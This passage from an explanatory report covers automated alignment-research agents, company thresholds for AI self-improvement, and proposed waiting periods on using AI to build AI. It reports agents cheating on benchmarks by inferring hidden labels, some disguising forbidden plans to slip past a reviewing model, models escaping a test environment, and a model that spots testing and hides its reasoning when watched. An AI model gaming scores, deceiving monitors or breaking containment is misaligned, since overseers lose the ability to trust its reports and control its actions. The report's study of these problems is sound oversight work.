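If the teacher scores 60 per cent and the strong model would score 80 per cent with correct labels (the ceiling), a method that scores 75 per cent recovers 15 of the 20 points between them, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75. In the main test, the models had to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer.

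Each agent had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting direction, and the agents shared findings and code in a forum. Comparing the agents' PGR of 0.97 with the human researchers' 0.23 somewhat overstates the agents' advantage. The humans only tuned four existing methods, while the agents had far more working time and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them adjust their methods to the test.

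Results on other tasks were more mixed. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematics and 0.47 on judging code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. Using one of the agents' methods to train Claude Sonnet 4 brought no significant improvement. Anthropic's summary calls this the most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, so the attempt provides little evidence about the best one.

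The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. Others worked out hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

#### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried a wider range of problems. They chose ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, sycophancy, privacy violations and compliance with jailbreaks. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. It then trained a small model for about 30 minutes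 on one chip. The score for each benchmark was the share of the remaining gap that the method closed:

closed = (score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75 per cent of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this percentage over three to five benchmarks. That mean is zero if a model fails to improve on any one benchmark. Agents could not copy behavior from a stronger model or train on benchmark questions, and a second AI system checked their code for violations before each run.

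Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. These methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing ideas. The agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

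In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65 per cent of the gap on a behavioral test, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. This shows a weaker model doing part of the work of finishing a stronger one. It doesn't show that the resulting model was nearly as well aligned overall as the released one, because Sonnet 5 could choose only the training data and the test covered just the ten failures.

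The main experiments qualify the results in *Safetywashing* by showing that agents can improve several safety scores within a fixed model while largely preserving its general abilities. Safety and capability are therefore at least partly separable in practice. But the experiments don't show that the agents' methods meet Hendrycks and Mazeika's stricter rule. Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid making models less useful, so they rejected a method if it clearly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They had no rule against raising those scores.

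#### The same agents can do other research

Little about these agents is specific to safety. Wen and colleagues' agents filtered noisy data, combined the predictions of several models and gave more weight to reliable labels, which are all general machine-learning techniques. One method kept the half of the training examples whose labels best fitted patterns the strong model already recognized. An engineer could use the same idea to train a better coding model. Wen and colleagues say that the agents' logs, including their failed experiments, would be useful for training future automated researchers.

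Chen and colleagues' agents search for a training method that raises a set of scores. If someone replaced the deception benchmarks with programming tests and changed the instructions, the agents could search for ways to improve capabilities in much the same way. A-Evolve-Training already post-trains a model in a similar way to do better on a capability benchmark. Anthropic has released the software for the ten-failure study so that others can adapt it. The release helps safety researchers who have no such system, and presumably anyone else who wants to automate post-training.

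The agents may even be better suited to capabilities research. Anthropic says that alignment research, unlike capabilities research, often involves "fuzzier" problems that are hard to score. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. Some serious failures may appear only when an agent works for days, which makes each experiment long and expensive. A system that depends on quick, reliable scores would then speed up capabilities research more than safety research, even if a safety team had built it.

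### Judging the unclear cases

The distinction between safety and capabilities research can be useful even if the line is blurred. Tax law distinguishes business expenses from private ones, although some trips are both. Most AI projects are fairly easy to classify. Making a large training run cheaper is capabilities research, and testing whether a finished model lies to its users is safety research. A rule could cover the clear cases and leave the rest to a reviewer.

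But the share of projects that are clearly safety or capabilities research matters less than how much the unclear ones contribute to capabilities. According to critics, RLHF, a single research program, advanced AI capabilities more than many projects that were openly about capabilities. Also, if a company may use its newest model only for safety research, its staff will have good reason to describe borderline work as safety.

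The company's own managers would be the easiest reviewers to appoint, because they know the work and can see the code, but they also benefit if the research is classified as safety research. An outside evaluator has less of a conflict but may lack the necessary information. The METR staff who work inside Anthropic, for example, have no access to the design of its models, which they might need to tell whether a new training method would make later models more capable. A government agency could demand access by law, but it would have to hire people who understand the research, and most of them work for AI companies.

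A reviewer would need more than a description of the project. Capability measurements from before and after the work would help, if they covered gains as well as losses, as would a record of who can use the method afterwards. When agents do the research, the reviewer also has to check that they describe it honestly. Of the 1,601 methods that Chen and colleagues monitored, 39 involved cheating, and in eight of those the agent disguised a forbidden plan to try to get it past the reviewer.

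## Thresholds for AI research ability in company safety policies

Some AI companies have promised to add safeguards once their models reach a stated level of ability at AI research. For a company that adopts one, such a capability threshold replaces the vague boundary between a capable system and a self-improving one with a test result that it has promised to act on. These thresholds reflect a concern about how fast self-improvement could happen. According to Transformer, OpenAI warned in 2023 that a system able to improve itself might produce a "concentrated burst of capability gains" too fast for people to anticipate or react to.

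### What the companies have written

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in the version of April 2025, sets two levels for AI self-improvement:

- **High.** The model's effect is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI must then have security controls that meet its High standard.
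- **Critical.** The model is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)", where R&D means research and development. OpenAI accepts either of two signs of this. One is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The other is a model "causing a generational model improvement", such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

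Security controls mainly protect a model's weights from theft, so the High level does little to slow OpenAI's own use of the model in research. For a model that reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. It doesn't list this requirement under self-improvement, although elsewhere it names a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response to a High rating in any category.

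Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of July 2026, has a single threshold for automated R&D, which the company can meet in two ways:

- **Substitution.** Its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at no more than five times the cost.
- **Dramatic acceleration.** Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". It compares the current pace with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research, and with the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

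In Anthropic's example, doubling the rate of progress requires algorithms to improve three times as fast as normal if computing power keeps growing at its usual rate. In a normal year, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, which together equal a ninefold increase in computing power. At double the rate, one year must bring as much progress as two normal years, equal to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). If computing power still only triples, algorithmic efficiency must rise 27-fold (81/3), which normally takes three years (3 × 3 × 3).

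Once it meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to:

- complete ambitious "moonshot" projects in security research;
- log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats from staff or from AI systems;
- assess its models' alignment systematically, partly with interpretability methods;
- find jailbreaks better than the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding them;
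- publish risk reports on all this, with review by at least one outside expert.

The condition used to be easier to meet. Before March 2025, Anthropic's threshold included the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". That month, Anthropic split this ability and dramatic acceleration into separate levels. The current policy refers to the entire research staff instead, so a model that could replace only one junior researcher would no longer meet the condition.

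In 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also had two levels for machine-learning research. A model reached one if it substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates, and the other if it could fully automate the work of a team of Google's AI researchers at comparable cost.

### One model, different verdicts

These conditions measure different things, mainly how closely a model resembles a human researcher and how much faster the company progresses. Companies can also measure how freely the model works without human direction, as Anthropic does in its R&D Automation Index, but neither its threshold nor OpenAI's depends on that measure alone. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes the index's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. By August 2026, AI was at least a collaborator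 in more than 90 per cent of the measured work, but no area had reached AL5.

A hypothetical company used to need 20 weeks to produce each new generation of models. It now has a model that writes, runs and debugs experiments as well as a good engineer, and each generation takes nine weeks. Researchers still choose the experiments and approve every run. If each generation still improves on the last by about as much, the company is progressing 20/9, or about 2.2, times as fast as before.

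| Condition | What it measures | Does the imagined model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Likeness to a human engineer | Yes |
| OpenAI, Critical: research-scientist agent | Likeness to a human scientist, at a superhuman level | No, people still choose the experiments |
| OpenAI, Critical: faster generations | Speed-up of progress | No, a generation would have to take four weeks |
| Anthropic, substitution | Likeness to the whole research staff, and cost | No |
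| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Speed-up of progress | Yes, if AI caused much of it and the trend points to more |
| Anthropic's index, AL5 | Freedom from human direction | No, people approve every run |

Conversely, a company could reach full RSI without progressing any faster. Anthropic's substitution condition would cover that case, which is a good reason to have both conditions.

A model's ability to work without human direction would be a poor threshold on its own, because whether it does so depends on how the company uses it as well as on what it can do. A company could stay below AL5 indefinitely by having someone click "approve" before each run.

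### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2", according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its "early warning threshold" by then. Zinner writes that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the report. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold in July.

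The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such measurement. The confidence interval for METR's October estimate ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Data this imprecise can show that a company is near the threshold but not which side it is on.

On November 6 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, went further and wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. She was giving her own opinion, had not worked on METR's study and had not seen the unredacted report. She argued that progress was roughly twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that automation was a plausible cause.

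METR's findings support the part about automation fairly well. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but couldn't account for how long it has lasted.

The doubling is less certain, because Anthropic's policy also requires a comparison with the rate it would expect now without AI. METR's central estimates, including a tentative one of AI's share, put Anthropic's progress at 1.9 times its old pace, compared with 1.2 times without AI. On those figures, AI makes Anthropic's current progress only about 1.6 times as fast, which is short of a doubling. The uncertainty is wide enough that Cotra could still be right.

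Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, so it had to file a prospectus on its business and risks with the American securities regulator. On November 2, it wrote in the prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, Zinner reports, it wrote that it had determined that it had met the threshold. It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on the results of its existing models.

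The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, stated that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the system card concerns a single model, while Anthropic's determination concerns the direction of the company's research. Anthropic determined that the threshold applies, but not whether AI had already doubled the pace.

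### Acceleration becomes visible late

Benchmark scores measure finished models, so they rise faster only after research has sped up. This is a serious weakness in a threshold meant to give warning. In October Anthropic told investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened.

OpenAI's speed condition would be met even later, because the model must sustain the faster pace for several months. At five times the 2024 pace, three months spent confirming it would bring as much progress as 15 months at the 2024 pace.

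Both companies partly address this by accepting earlier evidence. OpenAI can act when it has a superhuman research-scientist agent, before that agent has sped anything up, and Anthropic can act on its forecasts. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than results. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts for future models but could not publish them, and Zinner notes that the filing gives no details of which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

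Companies can also set lower thresholds. OpenAI uses High as an earlier milestone, and intends to have made significant progress by then on the safety research and security it will need at Critical. Anthropic acknowledges that it may make sense to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards. Its old condition about an entry-level researcher was roughly a threshold of this kind.

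### The choice of baseline

Whether progress has doubled depends on the baseline period. Suppose a company's models gained 10 points a year on some index until 2024, then 15 points a year in 2025 because of a new training method, and now gain 21. Progress is now 2.1 times as fast as in the early period but only 1.4 times as fast as in 2025.

Anthropic's rule limits the choice of baseline by requiring the fastest sustained rate without significant AI contributions, but someone still has to decide when those contributions became significant. According to Zinner, Anthropic said in its August risk report that it was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, though it believed AI had become key to sustaining it. If so, part of 2025 could arguably be included in the baseline, which would make the threshold harder to meet.

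OpenAI's fixed 2024 baseline is harder to manipulate but becomes less informative over time. A company with several times as many chips as it had in 2024 may produce new models faster without any help from AI, so OpenAI would have to work out how much of the speedup its model caused.

### Companies judge their own results

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and then inform the board. All of these people work for or oversee a company that profits from continuing to develop AI.

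*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that independent bodies should decide instead. It notes that outside organizations tested GPT-5.5's biological and cyber abilities and whether it deliberately underperforms on tests, but none tested self-improvement. It also says OpenAI has not defined what would meet the Critical standard, or how a "superhuman research-scientist" differs from a system that outperforms people on narrow tasks. That distinction matters because models already beat experts at some optimization problems but cannot run a research program.

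A dispute about cybersecurity shows how much such wording leaves open to interpretation. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked another company. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this did not meet the Critical threshold, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold works. Fortune also reported the view that Critical might require a more severe vulnerability, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a newer model, but it kept GPT-5.6 Sol's rating at High.

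Outside evaluators can make a company's judgment easier to challenge. Anthropic's policy requires reviewers to have no financial interest in the company and allows them to publish criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. The terms of actual reviews have varied. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

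METR had much more data for its work on acceleration, and its review gave the public a reason to doubt Anthropic's August figure. But Anthropic still decided whether the threshold had been met. The company then declared the threshold met, which suggests that companies don't always interpret uncertain evidence in their own favor. Anthropic's legal duty not to mislead investors may have contributed to that decision.

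### What changes after the threshold

Anthropic had begun some of the planned safeguards before its determination. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal of outperforming its bug bounty as completed on October 6, after a comparison that covered its safeguards against biological weapons. Business Today reports that a monitor also checks each action by Anthropic's research agents before they carry it out, and that about 30,000 of these agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform in August. The monitor blocked over 20,000 of the more than a billion decisions that Anthropic analyzed, or roughly one in 47,000. These figures don't show how many harmful actions the monitor missed.

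The policy contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry. At this threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that neither state-backed thieves nor its own chief executive could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally", because a careful company that paused might fall behind less careful ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee about the February 2026 rewrite, predicted that the move away from hard commitments would upset some people, and said that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

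Anthropic's one remaining commitment to delay development applies if it has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic calls a model highly capable if it concludes that the model crosses the automated R&D threshold. Once it has applied that label, heavily redacted risk reports must also undergo outside review. But the November determination concerned the company's overall progress and did not identify a particular model, so it is unclear whether either duty has taken effect.

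OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical threshold is stricter on paper, but it lasts only until OpenAI specifies safeguards it considers adequate.

Anthropic slowed down in several ways, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. It pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model, paused the general release of new frontier models, and adopted a 14-day waiting period before using new ones to improve their successors. It also postponed the pre-training of its next model, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks to January 2027. The delay let it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said the delay was proactive and that no incident had prompted it.

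## Proposed bans and waiting periods on using AI to build AI

Company thresholds take effect when a model or research program reaches a certain level, which has proved hard to measure. Several proposals partly avoid this problem by restricting what people do with AI systems. For example, a rule might bar a developer from using its newest model to write training code for the next one, whether or not either model counts as self-improving. Such a rule must still specify who it applies to, which work may continue, and how to detect breaches.

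### Bans on improvement without people

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and published a list of red lines for AI development. One was that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covered building new systems of similar or greater ability as well as making exact copies. The scientists addressed it to every developer, but it was not legally binding. They also wanted governments to register models and training runs above a certain size or capability. A government could learn from such a register that a large run was taking place, but not how much of the design had come from AI.

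People at AI companies currently approve and assist with nearly all such work, so the red line allows most of what those companies do. It also sets no minimum for human involvement, so it is unclear how much "assistance" would require beyond clicking "approve".

In September 2026 OpenAI took a similar position, saying that full RSI should wait until developers can do it safely. This would not restrict automating AI research as long as people take part, and outsiders would probably learn that people had stopped taking part only if OpenAI or its staff told them. On November 30 OpenAI added that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier laboratory to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the statement gives no numerical threshold, no timeline and no body to enforce it.

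The Future of Life Institute wants limits immediately. In October 2025 it organized a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Like OpenAI, the institute would allow development once it was safe, but it would not let the developer decide whether it was safe.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's* (2026), it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. The pause would be easier to apply because it restricts an activity, whereas the ban covers a kind of system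 and would require someone to decide when a model had surpassed people.

Representative Ro Khanna has proposed a Human Control Over AI Act. Any law on self-improving AI would need a definition that covers an agent designing its successor but not an agent saving a note about how to run a project's tests, although both could improve performance. This is a good reason to regulate a specific use of AI instead.

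### MIRI's limits on research

MIRI published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would go much further. A coalition of countries led by the United States and China would stop development toward superintelligence, but people could keep using existing AI applications. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, and governments would monitor runs above 10²². They would also track AI chips and register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A cluster of 16 H100s, running at about 40 per cent of its maximum speed, would take roughly five years to reach the upper limit.

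A cap on calculations becomes weaker as algorithms improve. If efficiency kept tripling every year, after five years developers could get the same result with 1/243 of the computation. A model that takes 10²⁴ calculations today would then need only about 4 × 10²¹, which is below the level at which monitoring starts.

For this reason the treaty would also forbid research that advances AI toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. This ban could cover ordinary experiments that nobody connects with self-improvement, such as a search for a more efficient network design. Breaches would be much harder to detect than a hidden data center, because a researcher can work out a new algorithm on paper and test it on a few chips. Governments would depend more on inspections, interviews and people willing to report their colleagues.

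### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026) outlines a law based on five principles, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (RSI). He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. The central passage, which the mathematician Olle Häggström quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), describes RSI as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models to speed up calculations on their chips and to write code for filtering data. At the other end is full RSI. Amodei thinks AI may soon be capable of it and that it would be dangerous for any company to attempt.

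Between these extremes, he proposes a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. He compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical article on a partisan site.

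The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, as Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*. The other four principles would also require:

- risk assessments whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use;
- testing by the government or licensed third parties, with the power to block releases and internal training;
- evaluators inside the companies, on the model of bank supervisors;
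- capability thresholds that block a model without matching gains in safety and security.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Alignment, security and other safety work can continue. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, and The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may extend the period.

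Suppose Anthropic finishes training a frontier model on March 1. Its safety researchers can use the model immediately, but its capabilities researchers have to use older ones until March 15. Under the proposed law they would have to wait until at least April 30.

The two rules also differ in wording. Anthropic's version depends on the aim of the research, so a safety project that unexpectedly makes the next model better at programming would seem to comply. The version for Congress covers using the model to "enhance" capabilities, which could include the same project because of its effect. But it applies only to work on future frontier models, while Anthropic's applies to work on future models of any size.

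#### How much time the waits would add

If each wait stopped progress completely, 14 days for each of six model generations would add 84 days, and 90 days each would add 540. But a waiting period only takes away the newest model. Researchers can keep working with older ones, so the actual delay depends on how much the new model would have helped:

time lost = w · (1 − 1/s)

Here w is the length of the wait, and s is how many times faster research would go with the new model than with the models still available. If the new model would double the speed of research, a company that waits 90 days does only as much work in that time as it could have done in 45 days with the new model, so it loses 45 days. The table gives the total for six generations, with the same s each time.

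| Effect of the new model on research speed | 14-day waits | 60-day waits | 90-day waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| 2 times as fast | 42 days | 180 days | 270 days |
| Research can't continue without it | 84 days | 360 days | 540 days |

The rule therefore slows development only slightly when a new model is only a little more useful than the last, and more as the improvement loop gets stronger. It also limits how short a generation can become. If a model could design and train its successor in a week, a 90-day wait would make each generation take at least 97 days, unless older models could do the same work. In the growth model described earlier, each generation can be shorter than the one before if there is no such limit.

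A company could reduce these delays by exploiting the wording. If it built ten models, each slightly better than the last, none might count as having "significantly greater capabilities" unless the agency compared each with the last model that had completed its wait. Developers also save copies of a model during training and could use them for research before the waiting period began, so a law would need to say when training ends and whether the wait covers earlier copies.

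### Three activities under each rule

The table below covers three kinds of work by a newly trained frontier model: suggesting the next few lines while an engineer writes training code for the next frontier model, working as an agent to tune a small model, and designing its own successor. The entries are inferences from the proposals' wording, and courts or companies might interpret some of it differently. The table omits Khanna's bill and the Future of Life Institute's call for limits.

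| Rule | Completing training code | Tuning a small model | Designing a successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 red line | Allowed, since a person writes the program | Allowed; the small model is weaker than the agent | Allowed only with human approval and assistance |
| OpenAI's position on full RSI | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed only while people take part |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Probably stopped during the pause | Probably allowed | Stopped during the pause, and permanently if the successor would be superintelligent |
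| MIRI's draft treaty | Banned if the training run is above the limit | Routine tuning allowed; research on better training methods may be banned | Banned |
| Legal waiting period | Banned for 60 to 90 days | Allowed unless it helps improve a frontier model | Banned for 60 to 90 days |
| Anthropic's own rule | Banned for 14 days | Banned for 14 days if the aim is greater capability | Banned for 14 days |

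A waiting period applies equally to code completion, the most routine use, and to the design of a successor. This seems excessive for code completion, but it makes the rule easier to follow, because a company can deny its capabilities teams all access to the new model instead of judging each task.

After 90 days, however, the waiting period alone would let the model design its entire successor without human help, so it would slow full RSI but not forbid it. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that Amodei's policies would "still allow the industry to get dangerously close to the line", Common Dreams reports. Lawmakers could fix this by also requiring people to direct and approve the design of each successor. The testing and thresholds in Amodei's other principles might stop a particular dangerous model, but they don't obviously require anyone to understand how it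 came about.

### Whether the waits are too short

Häggström calls the 14-day offer inadequate. He supposes that Anthropic would lose control of AI after six more generations, and calculates that the waits would delay this by 84 days. He calls this estimate optimistic because it assumes that six generations remain and that no progress takes place during the waits. The delay would be even shorter if a company continued its research with older models.

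Amodei answers that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting immediately on the next generation. He would also like the legal waiting period to be longer than 14 days and to come with the power to block a model. Häggström replies that Anthropic should not make its longer wait conditional on what competitors do. He argues that a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, and he wants Anthropic to stop unilaterally. Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller, or that stopping would give the lead to a less careful company, has less reason to accept this argument.

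The right length for a waiting period also depends on what people can learn during it. METR's study of Anthropic lasted 78 days, so a comparable investigation would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. That study covered the whole company, and testers can usually evaluate a single model faster.

More days might not help if the tests are unreliable. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), testers found that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less. Good behavior over 90 days of such tests would be weak evidence that the model was safe to use in developing its successor. The wait would be more useful if researchers spent it finding better tests, or if the agency extended it whenever the results were unclear.

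### Who decides what counts as safety work

Anthropic's exemption allows safety researchers to study a new model before it helps with anything else. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which work qualifies. Amodei's essay also does not mention anyone checking the 14-day period, recording which jobs used the model or publishing those records. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's own warning against relying on big technology companies to regulate themselves "as a complete solution". He was arguing for a law instead of the kind of self-regulation that Anthropic's voluntary rule represents, with no outside check.

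Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge whether work is for safety or capabilities. That helps with the conflict of interest, but many projects are both. For example, a safety team might ask the new model to write a filter that removes examples of deception from training data, and the filter might also raise programming scores. An evaluator could reasonably call this safety research, but the model would still have helped to build a more capable successor within its first 14 days.

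A stricter rule could let safety researchers use the model freely but keep the code, data and methods it produced out of capabilities research until the wait was over. The evaluator would then have to check where files went, which is easier than judging what a project is for. Ideas are harder to contain, since a researcher who learned something useful from the new model could apply it to capabilities work during the two weeks. The restriction would also delay safety improvements to the next model if they depended on the restricted results.

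### How anyone would notice a breach

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes Anthropic's earlier call for coordination on recursive self-improvement as a proposal for arms control. The comparison is helpful mainly because it shows that AI rules lack a similar way to verify compliance. Satellites can photograph missile silos and inspectors can count warheads, but a data center where a new model writes training code looks the same from outside as one where an older model answers customers. The pace of self-improvement is even harder to measure, because it depends on what the models contributed and how much better their successors became.

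Chips are the closest thing to missiles because they can be counted, which is why MIRI's treaty relies so heavily on tracking them. A count of a company's chips would show how large its training runs and experiments could be, but not whether a particular model had been used in them.

OpenAI has suggested a way to follow progress itself. As thezvi reports in *AI #197*, the company published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a measure that could help to pace the frontier. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text:

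perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of words in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th word before seeing it. (In practice, models predict pieces of words.) If a model gives every correct word a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so a faster fall in perplexity would suggest faster progress in pre-training.

An agency could use this measure to compare generations of models, provided every company tested its models on the same secret text. But it captures little of the gains from post-training, and it can't distinguish progress made by AI from progress made by people with more chips. It would be more useful for enforcing a limit on the overall pace of progress than for checking a waiting period.

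Checking whether a company is observing a waiting period requires access to its systems. The company could keep the new model on separate computers and record every request, including who sent it, for which project, and where the result went. An evaluator could then pick requests at random and follow them up. These checks would probably miss an engineer who asked the new model one question and typed the answer into another program. They would be much more likely to catch the breach that matters most for self-improvement, which is thousands of agents running experiments for days, because those agents would use a great deal of computing power.

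Amodei already described a similar role for evaluators in his September essay. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that the companies have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Partial access may be enough to show that capabilities researchers used the new model, but the unclear cases described earlier would be harder to judge.

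### Regulators and the companies they regulate

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei's plan depends entirely on the regulator. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei says a great deal about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also expects existing companies to write the rules and keep newcomers out. Exempting developers far from the frontier would protect most small companies. But Tech Trenches points out that a new company trying to reach the frontier would eventually face the same testing and waiting as Anthropic, with much less money.

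Anthropic's lobbying gives this worry some support. In October 2026 the company was promoting a 37-page draft bill in Congress that was much weaker than Amodei's outline. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state rules on disclosure and outside evaluation, though an Anthropic policy lead later said the company would revise that language. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agreed with many of Amodei's proposals but wrote in a public post quoted by Common Dreams that people should now judge Anthropic by what it does. He suggested writing the strong bill that the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it. Amodei's essay doesn't cite any bill text or name a sponsor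 for the speed limit.

Amodei's outline leaves some protection if the federal agency fails, for example if it is captured and approves short waits and weak tests. States could pass stricter laws, and companies would remain liable for harm they caused by not taking reasonable care, even if they had complied with the regulations. Mowshowitz strongly supports both points.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so a case-by-case system could let companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". This could happen even if officials were honest. A fixed waiting period depends less on this judgment than a safety test does, because it applies whatever the test results are. But deciding whether to extend or end it would still require the judgment that Westover and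 Sheffield doubt anyone can make reliably.

### Rivals who don't wait

A company that waits alone risks losing customers, investors and researchers to competitors. 80,000 Hours notes that under OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, the company might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Companies could agree to wait together, but Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A law requiring every frontier developer to wait would solve this problem within the United States. The requirement would be substantial, since Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

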